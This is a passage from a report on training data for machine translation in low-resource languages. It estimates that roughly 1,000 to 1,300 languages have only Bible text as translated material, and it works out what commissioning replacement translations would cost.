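| Commissioned translations | 115 in SMOL, 109 in MeDLEy | Translators' fees | English source, little outside review | The company that pays |
| Translated news | 21 in the African collection | Journalists and translators | Formal, absent in most small languages | Publishers and research groups |
| Recorded conversation | No comparable count | Transcription | Privacy | Archives, sometimes speakers |
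| Community-run datasets | Dozens, in separate projects | Years of work by speakers | Small and scattered | Speakers, where the terms say so |

### Languages with no substitute for scripture

Outside scripture, only dictionaries and commissioned translations offer material that developers can readily use for translation in a hundred or more languages. Besides SMOL and MeDLEy, the commissioned translations include a professionally translated set of about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences in 39 languages. Together, these three sets cover at most 263 languages, assuming no overlap. That leaves at least 1,300 of the roughly 1,600 languages with a Bible in Meta's training data without any such translations.

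Counting text of any quality gives a somewhat lower figure. After the Bible, the widest sources of translated sentences that Alastruey and colleagues list cover about 500 languages each. If these are mostly the same 500, about 1,100 languages have translated sentences only from the Bible. The number could be lower if the sources overlap less, but some languages have only a handful of sentences in those sources. The training data for GlotLID, the language identification program, has only Bible text for 1,254 languages. So among the texts that developers have collected, scripture probably has no substitute yet for about 1,000 to 1,300 languages.

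For these languages, the realistic choice in the next few years is between a model trained on scripture with a small amount of other text and no model. Alastruey and colleagues found that translation quality changed noticeably at about 40,000 translated sentences, which is roughly a Bible plus at least one more source. They measured this on Bible verses, so the effect on everyday sentences could be quite different. A community may reasonably prefer no model, as Tenondé Porã did for a time.

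At an illustrative rate of 20 US cents a word, translating as much text as SMOL has for an average language would cost about $10,000 per language, or roughly $13 million for 1,300 languages. Finding a fluent translator for each language, and a second speaker to check the work, would be much harder than raising the money. In many of these languages, the people with the most experience of written translation are the ones who worked on the Bible.
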